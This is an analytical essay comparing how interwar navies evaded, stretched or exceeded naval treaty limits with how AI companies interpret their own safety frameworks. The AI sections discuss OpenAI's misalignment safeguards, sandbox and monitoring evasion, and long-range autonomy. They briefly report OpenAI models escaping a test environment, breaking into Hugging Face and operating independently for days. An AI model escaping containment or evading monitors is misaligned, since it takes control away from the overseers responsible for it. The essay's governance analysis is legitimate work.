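In a February 1927 message to Congress, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, President Calvin Coolidge wrote that competition "stifled" in battleships and carriers was bound to appear sooner or later in the classes the treaty did not limit. He acknowledged that some powers had ambitious programmes, but he did not believe this competition had begun. He had a political motive for saying that it had not, because a race already under way would have strengthened the case of a group in Congress that was trying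 to authorise ten more cruisers. He was right, though, that the United States had hardly joined in.

Japan's navy had a further reason to build smaller ships, because the treaty limited it to 60 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships. Its planners expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific in a war. They planned to weaken it on the way with submarines, carrier aircraft and night torpedo attacks by destroyers, and then fight a decisive battle on better terms. From 1928 Japan completed Fubuki-class destroyers, which displaced about 1,750 tons and carried six 5-inch guns, an unusually heavy armament for the time. Hall finds that in the 1930s Japan had more cruisers than the United States and more submarines than either Western power.

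Some of this demand predated the treaty. Fanning records that Japan's 1920 building plan included twelve cruisers, thirty-two destroyers and twenty-eight submarines. But the fixed battleship ratio made these other ships more important, and until 1930 no rule limited their number.

### The Geneva conference of 1927

Coolidge invited the other Washington powers to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined, mainly because they would not settle naval limits separately from those on armies and air forces. The United States, Britain and Japan opened talks without them in Geneva on 20 June 1927.

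The American delegates proposed applying the Washington ratio to each class of ship, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain. The British Admiralty instead calculated how many cruisers it needed. It wanted five for every three battleships, which came to 25, and another 45 to protect merchant shipping on 80,000 miles of trade routes. About twelve of those 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving roughly one for every 2,500 miles. The same method gave the United States 47 cruisers in all and Japan 21.

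Hall doubts that Britain needed so many. In the First World War, submarines had threatened its food supply far more than surface raiders had, and the main defence against submarines was destroyers. But even if Britain's claim was sound, it would have been awkward for the conference. Britain could accept fewer battleships if its rivals did the same, because the main job of a battleship was to fight other battleships. This claim, however, rested on the length of Britain's trade routes, which stayed the same whatever the other navies gave up.

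The two navies also wanted different ships. Britain had bases all over the world and preferred many small cruisers with 6-inch guns, along with a strict limit on large ones. The Americans preferred fewer ships with long range and 8-inch guns. Admiral Hilary Jones, the American naval adviser, claimed the right to twenty-five 10,000-ton cruisers, which surprised his secretary of state, since the navy had planned for only eighteen. Jones would not discuss a total above 400,000 tons. The conference had been called to limit cruisers, but estimates of Britain's request ran from 462,000 to 596,000 tons, well above the roughly 381,000 tons that the whole British Empire had built or under construction.

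In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that the Americans seemed likely to accept. Britain would have 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, plus an allowance for over-age ships. The limit on 8-inch cruisers would be twelve for Britain and eight for Japan. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, objected. The Cabinet recalled its delegates to London and sent them back with harder terms, and the Americans refused to give up the right to put 8-inch guns on new cruisers. The conference ended without a treaty on 4 August. Lord Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, resigned from the government over it.

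Part of the failure was avoidable. Neither government had sounded out the other beforehand, and admirals controlled the technical talks. William Shearer, a lobbyist for American shipbuilders, lobbied journalists in Geneva, though Hall thinks his influence is impossible to measure. The July compromise suggests that better diplomacy might have produced a deal. Still, five years without limits had made a deal harder, because each navy had ships on order and officers committed to a particular design.

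The American programme grew after Geneva. It went from eight 8-inch cruisers in 1926 to twenty-three by 1930, according to Britain's naval minister, quoted in a newspaper report held by Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

### The carrier *Ryujo*

The cruiser rule encouraged navies to build cruisers up to 10,000 tons, but the carrier rule gave them a reason to keep carriers below that size, because until 1930 carriers that small did not count toward a navy's carrier allowance.

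Japan had the most to gain from this. It had converted two unfinished capital ships, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, into carriers and declared them at 26,900 tons each, using about two-thirds of its 81,000-ton allowance. The navy therefore planned its next carrier, the *Ryujo*, at about 8,000 tons and laid the keel in November 1929. A ship that small could carry only about 24 aircraft, so the navy later added a second hangar to double that number.

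The London treaty closed this gap five months after work began on the *Ryujo*, which then counted towards Japan's total. The design was a clear case of substitution, but Japan completed no other carrier to the same plan, and no race followed. Small carriers were poor value, so it is uncertain how many Japan would have built if the gap had stayed open.

### What the 1930 treaty closed and what it left open

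Charles Adams, the US navy secretary, told senators that one American aim in London had been to end naval competition by limiting every class of warship. An abstract of the hearings, the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), records his evidence along with that of many officers who disliked the result. The treaty text on NavWeaps sets these limits for the three powers that accepted them:

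| Class | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Other cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The limits in the first two rows settled the Geneva dispute by letting the Americans have more large cruisers and the British more small ones. They stopped the race, though at a fairly high level. The American limit of eighteen large cruisers was five below the 1930 programme but more than twice the 1926 programme. Britain gave up three planned 8-inch cruisers, while Japan stayed at twelve.

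The drafters also tried to stop navies from substituting one limited class for another. A navy could transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, but only up to 10 per cent of the receiving class's limit. No more than 16 per cent of destroyer tonnage could be in ships above 1,500 tons, so that navies could not turn all their destroyers into something like small cruisers. Within weeks of signing, the United States got Japan and Britain to confirm in writing that a navy could not replace an old 6-inch cruiser with a new 8-inch one.

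Several American admirals would have preferred a single tonnage limit that each navy could use as it chose. Rear Admiral Chase told the U.S. Senate committee that identical ships do not serve two navies equally well, because the navies operate in different conditions. Admiral William Pratt, who supported the treaty, thought negotiators should stick to the fighting strength of fleets, which they could measure reasonably well. He argued that trying to allow for trade routes too would make the claims too complicated to settle. Both men had a point, but a single total also lets every navy put its tonnage into whichever type of ship is most threatening.

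Warships of 600 tons or less were still exempt, and Japan designed the Chidori class of torpedo boats to come in just under that figure while carrying much of a destroyer's armament. The ships were dangerously top-heavy, and one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

The 1930 treaty left a larger gap for cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches. It capped their total tonnage but not the number of guns on each ship, and a single ship could still displace 10,000 tons. Japan used this freedom to build the Mogami class, which carried fifteen such guns, and Britain and the United States then built large 6-inch cruisers too. The treaty had ended competition in the number of 8-inch cruisers, but the three navies were soon competing in large cruisers with smaller guns.

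Hall observes that as the French and Italian fleets of smaller ships grew outside these caps, French submarine strength overtook Britain's. Britain was within its limits and France had none on these ships, but Britain had less security than it had expected when it agreed to the caps.

### What the treaty still saved

Although rivalry moved to cruisers, the treaty still saved a great deal. It set battleship tonnages below existing levels, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference, so most signatories scrapped large numbers of ships. Hughes's original plan would have scrapped 846,000 tons of American capital ships, half of them old and half still under construction, and 583,000 tons of British ones.

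Cruisers were also much cheaper than capital ships. In 1920 the Admiralty had wanted eight new capital ships for £84 million, or £10.5 million each, while a British treaty cruiser cost about £2 million. At those prices, the 31 treaty cruisers that the three powers were building or planning in 1926 would have cost about as much as six capital ships. The American scrap list alone included fifteen unfinished capital ships, though shipyards had already spent part of the money on some of them. The powers would have needed some new cruisers even without a treaty, so only part of the cruiser spending replaced spending on capital ships.

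The ships they gave up were the most powerful afloat, and no number of treaty cruisers could fully replace them in a line of battle. Technical change also slowed. Hall judges that a capital ship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, which was unusual for peacetime. He attributes this to smaller research budgets and slower building as well as the limits on size.

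Despite these savings, the cruiser dispute did political damage, and relations between Britain and the United States reached their lowest point of the period after Geneva. Still, the powers were better off on balance competing in cruisers than in battleships. A partial limit can be worth having if the activity that replaces the limited one is cheaper or less dangerous. That condition is less certain to hold for AI, because a model that a company keeps for its own use may be just as capable as one it sells.

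### What the AI commitments leave out

AI commitments have gaps too, but that does not show that companies have shifted effort into them. The evidence for cruisers is good because work on battleships stopped, governments then ordered cruisers, and admirals cited each other's orders when asking for more. Similar evidence for AI would have to show that a commitment stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do, and that the company then put more money or staff into something the commitment did not cover. No public evidence shows this for any of the main gaps.

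The White House commitments of July 2023 had one such gap. Where they referred to particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so models already on sale were exempt. The wording doesn't make clear whether that frontier moves. If it stays where it was in 2023, the commitments cover nearly every major model since. If it moves as models improve, they cover only a model that beats everything already released, and a company slightly behind the leader could release its next model without being covered.

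A company trying to avoid these promises would have kept its new models just below the frontier. The leading developers have instead competed to release the most powerful model, because that attracts customers and investors. They also sell smaller models, but they have an ordinary commercial reason to, since small models cost less to run. The gap in the scope rule therefore does not seem to have changed what companies build. This is partly because the commitments require so little. The Washington treaty left shipyards without battleships to build, whereas a promise to test a model before release frees no money or engineers for anything else.

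Internal use of models before release is probably a more serious gap. The White House commitments called for testing before release, so a company could use a new model for its own research for months before it had to finish any tests. Companies also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft, but that does little about what the model itself might do or how its developer uses it.

Companies do use models this way. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said its staff were already using the model for programming, sales and customer support. That was four months before the first White House commitments, so the practice cannot have begun as a way to avoid them. If companies had since delayed releases to avoid testing, outsiders would find it hard to tell. Yearbooks listed the number of British cruisers, but no similar public record shows which models a company runs internally or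 what it uses them for.

Later commitments have narrowed this gap somewhat, as the 1930 treaty did for smaller warships. The Seoul commitments and the Joint Commitment both cover some of what happens before release, but neither sets a common rule for how a company may use a model it has not released. Substitution would become much more likely if a company's safety framework began to block releases but let staff continue using the same models. The company could then keep most of the research advantage while complying with its own rules.

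A measure can also become less useful because technology changes, even if nobody is trying to evade it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A year later OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers partly by using more computing power while it worked on a question. A threshold based on training does not count that computing. The shift resembles substitution, but developers adopted the method because it improved results. They had little reason to design around the threshold, since it only required them to report.

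The remaining gap is that some companies have not signed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was not among the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, and in January 2025 it released a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. Amazon and Microsoft signed the first White House commitments but not the Joint Commitment.

None of this shows that investors or researchers moved to these companies to escape the commitments. DeepSeek's rise has more obvious explanations, including skilled engineers, a wealthy parent company and strong demand for models that anyone can download. A company that has not signed may still test its models carefully or be bound by its own country's laws. Even so, non-signatories can put pressure on signatories. France had never accepted a limit on submarines, so it was not evading one by building them in the 1930s, but Britain still had to take them into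 account when deciding how long it could safely keep its own promises.

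## Interpreting the definitions to gain an advantage

A navy could also gain an advantage within the limits by interpreting the restrictions on a type of ship generously. Nobody had the authority to overrule it, since the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States names no court or committee to settle disputes about meaning. Under Article XXI, a power could call a conference if it thought changed circumstances had affected its naval security, and the United States had to arrange one after eight years to consider new technology. But a conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so a power that benefited from a generous interpretation could block any amendment that ruled it out.

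Each government therefore interpreted the treaty for itself, often out of its rivals' sight. It had to report a new capital ship's standard displacement and main dimensions, but not which weights it had counted. In the repeated game described earlier, cheating restarts the race because both sides recognise it as cheating. But a government that believed it had complied would see any retaliation as the first breach, so a rival that learned of a generous interpretation often found it easiest to adopt the same one.

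### The 3,000-ton allowance

The 1922 treaty banned the rebuilding of existing capital ships and carriers, except to defend them against aircraft and submarines. For that purpose, a navy could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship as thicker decks or as bulges, which are compartments along the outside of the hull that absorb a torpedo's explosion. It could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or "general type of mounting" of the main guns, apart from some exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. Allowing the defensive additions was sensible, since many of the ships dated from before aircraft and submarines were serious threats.

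The United States applied this 3,000-ton allowance to the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, two unfinished battlecruisers it was converting into carriers. Article IX capped such conversions at 33,000 tons each. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the navy could not make effective carriers out of these hulls at that weight, so the government held that it could add the allowance to the cap. The ships displaced 36,000 tons, but for most of their careers the navy listed them at 33,000 with a qualifying note.

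The American case was arguable but fairly weak. The allowance did cover carriers, but only "retained" ones, and it was for strengthening "existing tonnage". The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* were still incomplete when the powers signed the treaty. Article IX also set a specific figure for conversions, and lawyers normally let a specific rule override a general one. The government did not hide what it was doing, which counts in its favour.

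The extra 6,000 tons were a small part of America's 135,000-ton carrier allowance, but they later let the navy build a larger carrier than it otherwise could have. In 1936 it laid down the *Wasp*, at about 14,700 tons, to use up what was left of the allowance. If the navy had counted the two older ships at their full weight, it would have had only about 9,000 tons left.

Navies used the same allowance on their battleships, as the drafters had intended. Japan started with its four Kongo-class battlecruisers in 1924. According to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, the navy strengthened their decks and underwater protection but left the engines alone, so the ships became slower. Their protection was now close to battleship standard, and in 1931 the navy reclassified three of them as battleships. Thicker decks also helped against shells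 fired from long range, which fall steeply. In Naval Gazing's view, the delegates in Washington had not realised this.

Japan's ten capital ships could gain at most 30,000 tons in total, about the weight of one more battleship, and America's eighteen could gain 54,000. These additions roughly preserved the ratio between the two fleets, so neither country had much reason to object.

The ban on changing gun mountings caused more trouble. As battles came to be fought at longer ranges, older ships needed to point their guns higher, and it was unclear whether altering a mounting to allow this changed its "general type". Britain and the United States disagreed at first, but both eventually took the permissive view, Naval Gazing reports. At the London conference of 1930, according to Osprey Publishing, the powers also agreed informally to allow more extensive modernisation. Japan promptly began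 radically rebuilding its older battleships, starting with the *Fuso* and the *Yamashiro*. Osprey Publishing doubts how much this improved the ships' defences, because the old designs limited what extra armour could do. In this case the parties loosened the rule by agreeing on a permissive interpretation of it.

### Water in the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*

Britain built two new battleships under the treaty, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. Their hulls had internal compartments below the waterline that the crew could fill with water to absorb the force of a torpedo. Britain did not count this water in the ships' standard displacement.

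The definition of standard displacement excluded fuel and reserve feed water but did not mention water carried as protection. A strict reader could argue that this water counted, because the definition covered a ship equipped for sea with everything it was meant to carry in war. Britain's reading, that the water did not count, also had some logic. Other designs used fuel oil for the same purpose, and since the treaty excluded fuel, counting the water would have penalised a navy for using water instead of oil.

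The dispute would have mattered little in practice, because the designers were so careful about weight that both ships came out under the 35,000-ton limit, the *Nelson* at about 33,300 tons and the *Rodney* at about 33,700. Counting the protective water would have put them over the limit only if it weighed more than about 1,700 tons on the *Nelson* or 1,300 on the *Rodney*. Britain gained some freedom in the design, but it did not use its full allowance.

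### Japanese ships designed for conversion

The 1930 treaty allowed Japan twelve cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, and Japan had already built or begun all twelve. It still had tonnage for cruisers with smaller guns. It declared the four ships of the Mogami class at 8,500 tons each and armed them with 6.1-inch guns in triple turrets. The designers made the turret mountings big enough to take a pair of 8-inch guns instead, and the navy installed the larger guns in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed.

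Japan gained four more 8-inch cruisers, a third more than the treaty had allowed, by rearming ships built with 34,000 declared tons from its allowance for cruisers with smaller guns. The treaty classified cruisers by the guns they carried, and these ships carried 6.1-inch guns while the limits lasted. The wording therefore supported Japan's classification, even though Japan's plans undermined the purpose of having two classes. Japan had to tell the other powers the calibre of the guns but not the size of the mountings, so they had little chance to object in time.

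The ships displaced roughly 11,000 tons, and no interpretation of standard displacement could bring that down to the declared 8,500. The declaration was therefore a breach, although the later change of guns was legal. Naval Gazing calls the class probably the worst violators of the treaty's tonnage limit.

Japan planned further ahead with its tenders, ships that supply and support other vessels or aircraft. The 1922 treaty defined a carrier as a ship designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft, and it exempted support ships not built to fight from its 10,000-ton limit on smaller warships. The 1930 treaty tightened this exemption. For example, exempt ships could go no faster than 20 knots and could not have equipment for landing aircraft.

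By then Japan had little of its carrier allowance left. It designed several tenders that a shipyard could quickly turn into carriers, including the submarine tenders *Taigei*, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki* and the seaplane tenders *Chitose* and *Chiyoda*. All five became light carriers between 1940 and 1944, each displacing between 11,000 and 13,500 tons and carrying about 30 aircraft. Together they displaced nearly 60,000 tons, compared with Japan's total carrier allowance of 81,000 tons.

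The 1922 ban on preparing ships in peacetime for conversion covered only merchant ships, not a navy's own support ships. Japan therefore had a fairly strong legal position, at least for a tender that stayed within the limits on speed and equipment. Only the *Taigei* was in service before the treaties expired, and Japan converted none of the five until it was free to build as many carriers as it liked. Japan gained a head start, but a smaller one than planned, since converting the *Taigei* took most of 1942.

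### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first model that OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. A model reaches that threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass all three sets of tests that the company used as warning signs. OpenAI therefore applied the classification as a precaution.

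OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing the danger at each threshold and the safeguards it calls for. At the High level for cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and the only condition is that the company uses the model on a large scale internally. But the next column, which describes the danger, refers to a model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*. This is the ability to carry out a long enough series of actions without human direction to complete something like a serious cyberattack.

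OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both capabilities. It said in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest otherwise, and it promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy or was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Five months of monitoring internal use of its coding models had suggested a low tendency to misbehave.

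In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports a fuller defence that an OpenAI spokesperson gave to Fortune. The spokesperson said that the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process. Indirect tests had shown no long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, had confirmed this. OpenAI was confident that it had complied with the law.

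The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, rejected this interpretation and said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also rejected it, saying the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and accused OpenAI of avoiding an admission that it had not followed its plan.

OpenAI's interpretation had some basis in the text. Besides the wording about the danger, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy as one possible argument that it is safe from misalignment. A separate table says a "potential response" to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any of the main categories. That would be partly redundant if a High rating in cybersecurity were always enough to require the report.

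In April 2025, before the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. He found the relevant passages confusing and considered whether autonomy was also necessary. He was a persistent critic of OpenAI and had no reason to help it, so the ambiguity was probably real. But he also thought cybersecurity was the only category that clearly triggered the safeguards, which favours the critics' interpretation.

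The critics had the better argument overall. The entry that sets the requirement mentions only internal use. If GPT-5.3-Codex was safe because it lacked autonomy, OpenAI could have argued this under the framework, in a safeguards report that the Safety Advisory Group would review. Instead, OpenAI concluded that the requirement did not apply. It acknowledged that its monitoring would not have been adequate for such a report, because the monitoring checked activity only afterwards and could not prevent harm. OpenAI had also written the text alone, and courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have made it clear.

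OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex might have High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that it had no robust tests for autonomy. Some results suggested that the model did have some. It completed 80 per cent of the simulated network attacks in one set of tests, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor, which OpenAI described as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the problems in another firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyberattacks. Given this mixed evidence, a precautionary approach would have assumed that the model might have long-range autonomy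 too.

The dispute is about more than a voluntary promise because a Californian law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them since January 2026. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, but the office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. OpenAI's official framework under the law is now its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines the cyber threshold in nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework but commits the company only to "appropriate" safeguards. If OpenAI had separated the two documents by February, it could have broken its Preparedness Framework without breaking the law.

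### The dispute over the Critical threshold

The argument returned in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said this clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident shows that the danger described in the framework, a model getting past the barriers around it, was realistic, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

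Critics also thought the models might have crossed the framework's higher threshold, Critical. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July models, but conceded that the phrase about severity left room for doubt because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were serious enough. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it considered the models Critical.

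In August the company took a more cautious approach to another model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested Astra might be Critical. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. This may fall short of the complete halt a strict reader would expect, although the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity monitored, so it was willing to pay for a cautious interpretation, at least after a serious incident. The estimate roughly indicates what extensive safeguards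 can cost, though OpenAI has not said what it saved in February.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's dispute was about whether a product was new enough to need new tests. On 12 February 2026 it released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that uses more computing power on difficult questions. The fullest account comes from the Midas Project, which made the complaint. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google promised in its safety framework to run evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

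The upgraded mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent without Deep Think, but the fairer comparison is with the previous version of Deep Think, for which Google reported 45.1 per cent in November 2025. The score therefore nearly doubled in three months, which is hard to describe as anything but a material increase in performance. A puzzle test does not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, is not limited to dangerous capabilities.

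When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that it had also run new safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to release. Seven days after the Deep Think upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own testing report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the upgrade, and that for seven days people were using a powerful model while the published tests covered only its predecessor.

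Google's first reply was a weak interpretation of the quoted promise. The same underlying model can become much more capable with more computing power or a better way of using it, so the test should have been how much performance improved. The second reply is stronger, because if Google did run new evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise and failed only to publish the results promptly. Outsiders could not check whether it ran them, and Gallagher's inference about the underlying model is plausible but unproven.

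Google may have avoided a delay of up to a week, or it may have saved only the work of publishing a report sooner. xAI had made a similar argument when it said its limit on dishonest answers did not apply to a coding model.

### What an agreed interpreter would have changed

An interpreter whom all the naval powers accepted would probably have changed their fleets very little. The United States would have lost 6,000 tons if the interpreter had ruled against it on the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. The *Nelson* and the *Rodney* had weight to spare. Japan was no longer bound by a treaty when it rearmed the Mogami class, and detecting the ships' false tonnage would have required an inspector rather than an interpreter. To rule on the tenders, an interpreter would have needed their plans and a way to decide whether a ship designed for conversion was already a carrier.

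How openly a government acted mattered more. The American position on the two carriers was on record, so other powers could object, copy it or allow for it in their own plans. Japan prepared for larger guns and new flight decks in secret, so its rivals could do none of these things. OpenAI acted more like the United States, publishing its interpretation in the system card on the day of release, where critics found it at once. But those critics could not respond as a rival navy could, by adding 3,000 tons to a ship of their own. Google, by contrast, explained its position only when asked.

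An interpreter could have made more difference to the AI companies, especially by ruling before a model's release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already partly filled this role, since it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. But the group consists of OpenAI leaders, and top management can reject its recommendations. An outsider might have accepted that the misalignment clause was ambiguous and still told OpenAI to write the safeguards report, because so much depended on a capability OpenAI could not measure well. To rule on Deep Think, the outsider would first have had to ask Google which model it ran on.

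## Exceeding the limits, and what others could detect

Some warships exceeded the limits on any reading of the treaties, and their governments reported false weights. An agreed interpreter could not have done anything about these ships unless someone found out what they weighed.

### Declared and actual weights

The table leaves out Japan's Mogami class, which the previous section covered. Weights are standard displacement in tons. The actual weights are rounded from the figures naval historians now generally use, and reference works differ by a few hundred tons.

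| Ships | Begun | Limit | Declared | Actual | Excess over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko class, Japan | 1924–25 | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 11,000 | 10% |
| Takao class, Japan | 1927–28 | 10,000 | 9,850 | about 11,350 | 14% |
| Zara class, Italy | 1929–31 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 | 13–17% |
| *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, Italy | 1934 | 35,000 | 35,000 | about 40,000 | 14% |
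| *Bismarck*, Germany | 1936 | 35,000 | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 17% |

Ships can gain weight by accident. Steel plates come from the mill slightly too thick, machinery turns out heavier than its maker promised, and naval staffs ask for more equipment once work has begun. Japan's excess was partly accidental. Yuzuru Hiraga designed the Myoko class to displace about 10,000 tons and left out torpedo tubes, which the naval staff then added. Japanese yards also struggled to control weight even on ships that stayed well under the treaty limit. The Furutaka-class cruisers, planned at about 7,100 tons, came out some 900 tons heavier.

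Poor estimates do not excuse Japan's later conduct. The first Furutakas were in service before Japan began the Takao class, so its designers knew how far a ship could exceed its planned weight. The navy could also work out a cruiser's real weight once it was complete, but it kept declaring the old figure. Honest errors should also fall on both sides of a limit. The *Pensacola*, one of the first American treaty cruisers, came out about 900 tons under the limit, and Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney* were under theirs too.

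Italy knowingly designed ships that exceeded the limits. Its navy wanted a cruiser with 8-inch guns, a speed of 32 knots and side armour 200 millimetres thick, and the designers could not fit all this into 10,000 tons. They reduced the armour to 150 millimetres, but the ship was still too heavy, and Italy built it anyway. It did the same with the Littorio class, whose final design was above 40,000 tons. By the time the first two entered service in 1940, other powers had used an escalator clause to raise the limit to 45,000 tons, so the ships would have been legal if Italy had started them four years later.

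Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty. In June 1935 it agreed with Britain to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of British tonnage, and a second agreement in 1937 applied the 35,000-ton limit to its individual ships. German designers were working on a ship much heavier than this limit when the yard laid the *Bismarck*'s keel in July 1936, so this excess was deliberate as well.

After the war, prosecutors at Nuremberg accused Germany of violating its naval agreement with Britain by building oversized capital ships and too many submarines. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) concluded that the evidence supported neither charge, and it is the source of the view that the naval powers evaded their treaties very little. The study was wrong about the capital ships, at least. The *Bismarck* was about 6,000 tons over the limit, and the battlecruisers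 *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, declared at 26,000 tons, each displaced about 32,000.

### France's open excess and the *Yamato*

France openly committed the largest breach by tonnage. The Washington treaty let France and Italy each begin 70,000 tons of replacement battleships before it expired at the end of 1936. France used 53,000 tons of its allowance on the *Dunkerque* and the *Strasbourg*. In October 1935 it laid down the 35,000-ton *Richelieu*, which put it 18,000 tons over. It laid down the *Jean Bart* in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired, which raised the excess to 53,000 tons. Italy's two battleships, which were secretly overweight, exceeded its allowance by only about 10,000 tons.

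When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had changed the situation itself by agreeing, without French consent, that Germany could have a fleet about a third the size of Britain's. This argument was legally weak, because the Anglo-German agreement did not alter any limit in the Washington treaty, and a power whose security had changed was supposed to ask for a conference. It was much stronger politically, since France now had to plan for new German and Italian battleships at once. Britain itself waited until 1 January 1937, the first day it was allowed, to lay down its next two battleships.

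Japan's *Yamato*, at more than 60,000 tons, is the most famous oversized ship of the period, but it did not breach the treaty limits. Japan laid the keel in November 1937, ten months after the limits had expired, and designing the ship earlier was legal because the treaty limited what a navy built or acquired. Workers built it behind screens, and the government refused to tell other powers what it was building. This secrecy alarmed other navies, but it was not a breach either, because Japan had not signed the 1936 treaty that required advance notice.

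### How navies estimated one another's ships

The 1968 study found no sign that negotiators of any of the naval treaties had considered an inspection agency. Navies apparently meant to rely on their attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, who visited shipyards, read the local press and talked to other officers. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency adds that attachés rarely complained that they had too little information to judge compliance.

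They could count ships easily and usually identify their guns. Weight was harder. An outsider had to estimate it from a ship's dimensions:

displacement = length × breadth × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

Thirty-five cubic feet of sea water weigh one ton. The block coefficient is the fraction of a rectangular box that the underwater hull would fill, which is around 0.6 for a fast battleship. The *Littorio* was 735 feet long, just under 108 feet wide and drew 31.5 feet. A box of that size holds about 71,000 tons of sea water, and the underwater hull filled about 62 per cent of it, so the ship weighed about 44,500 tons fully loaded.

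Small errors in these figures change the estimated displacement a great deal. An observer who took the coefficient to be 0.60 would have underestimated the displacement by about 1,800 tons. Each foot of draught added about 1,400 tons, so Italy could have hidden the whole excess by understating the draught by three and a half feet. Photographs show a ship's length and breadth but not its draught, which is under water. Germany reported a shallow draught for the *Bismarck*, and some British planners took this as a sign that the ship was meant for the Baltic.

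The definition of standard displacement made violations even harder to detect because it excluded fuel. The *Littorio* carried about 4,000 tons of oil, nearly as much as its illegal excess, so even an observer who knew the ship's exact weight at sea would have had to estimate how full its tanks were.

A dry dock removed much of this uncertainty. In August 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, one of the Zara class, and it went to Gibraltar for repairs. To settle a ship safely on the blocks, dockyard staff have to know its draught and hull shape, from which they can calculate its weight. The British found that the *Gorizia* was well above 10,000 tons. They learned this more than four years after Italy completed the ship, and only because of an accident.

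### The suspected fortification of Japan's islands

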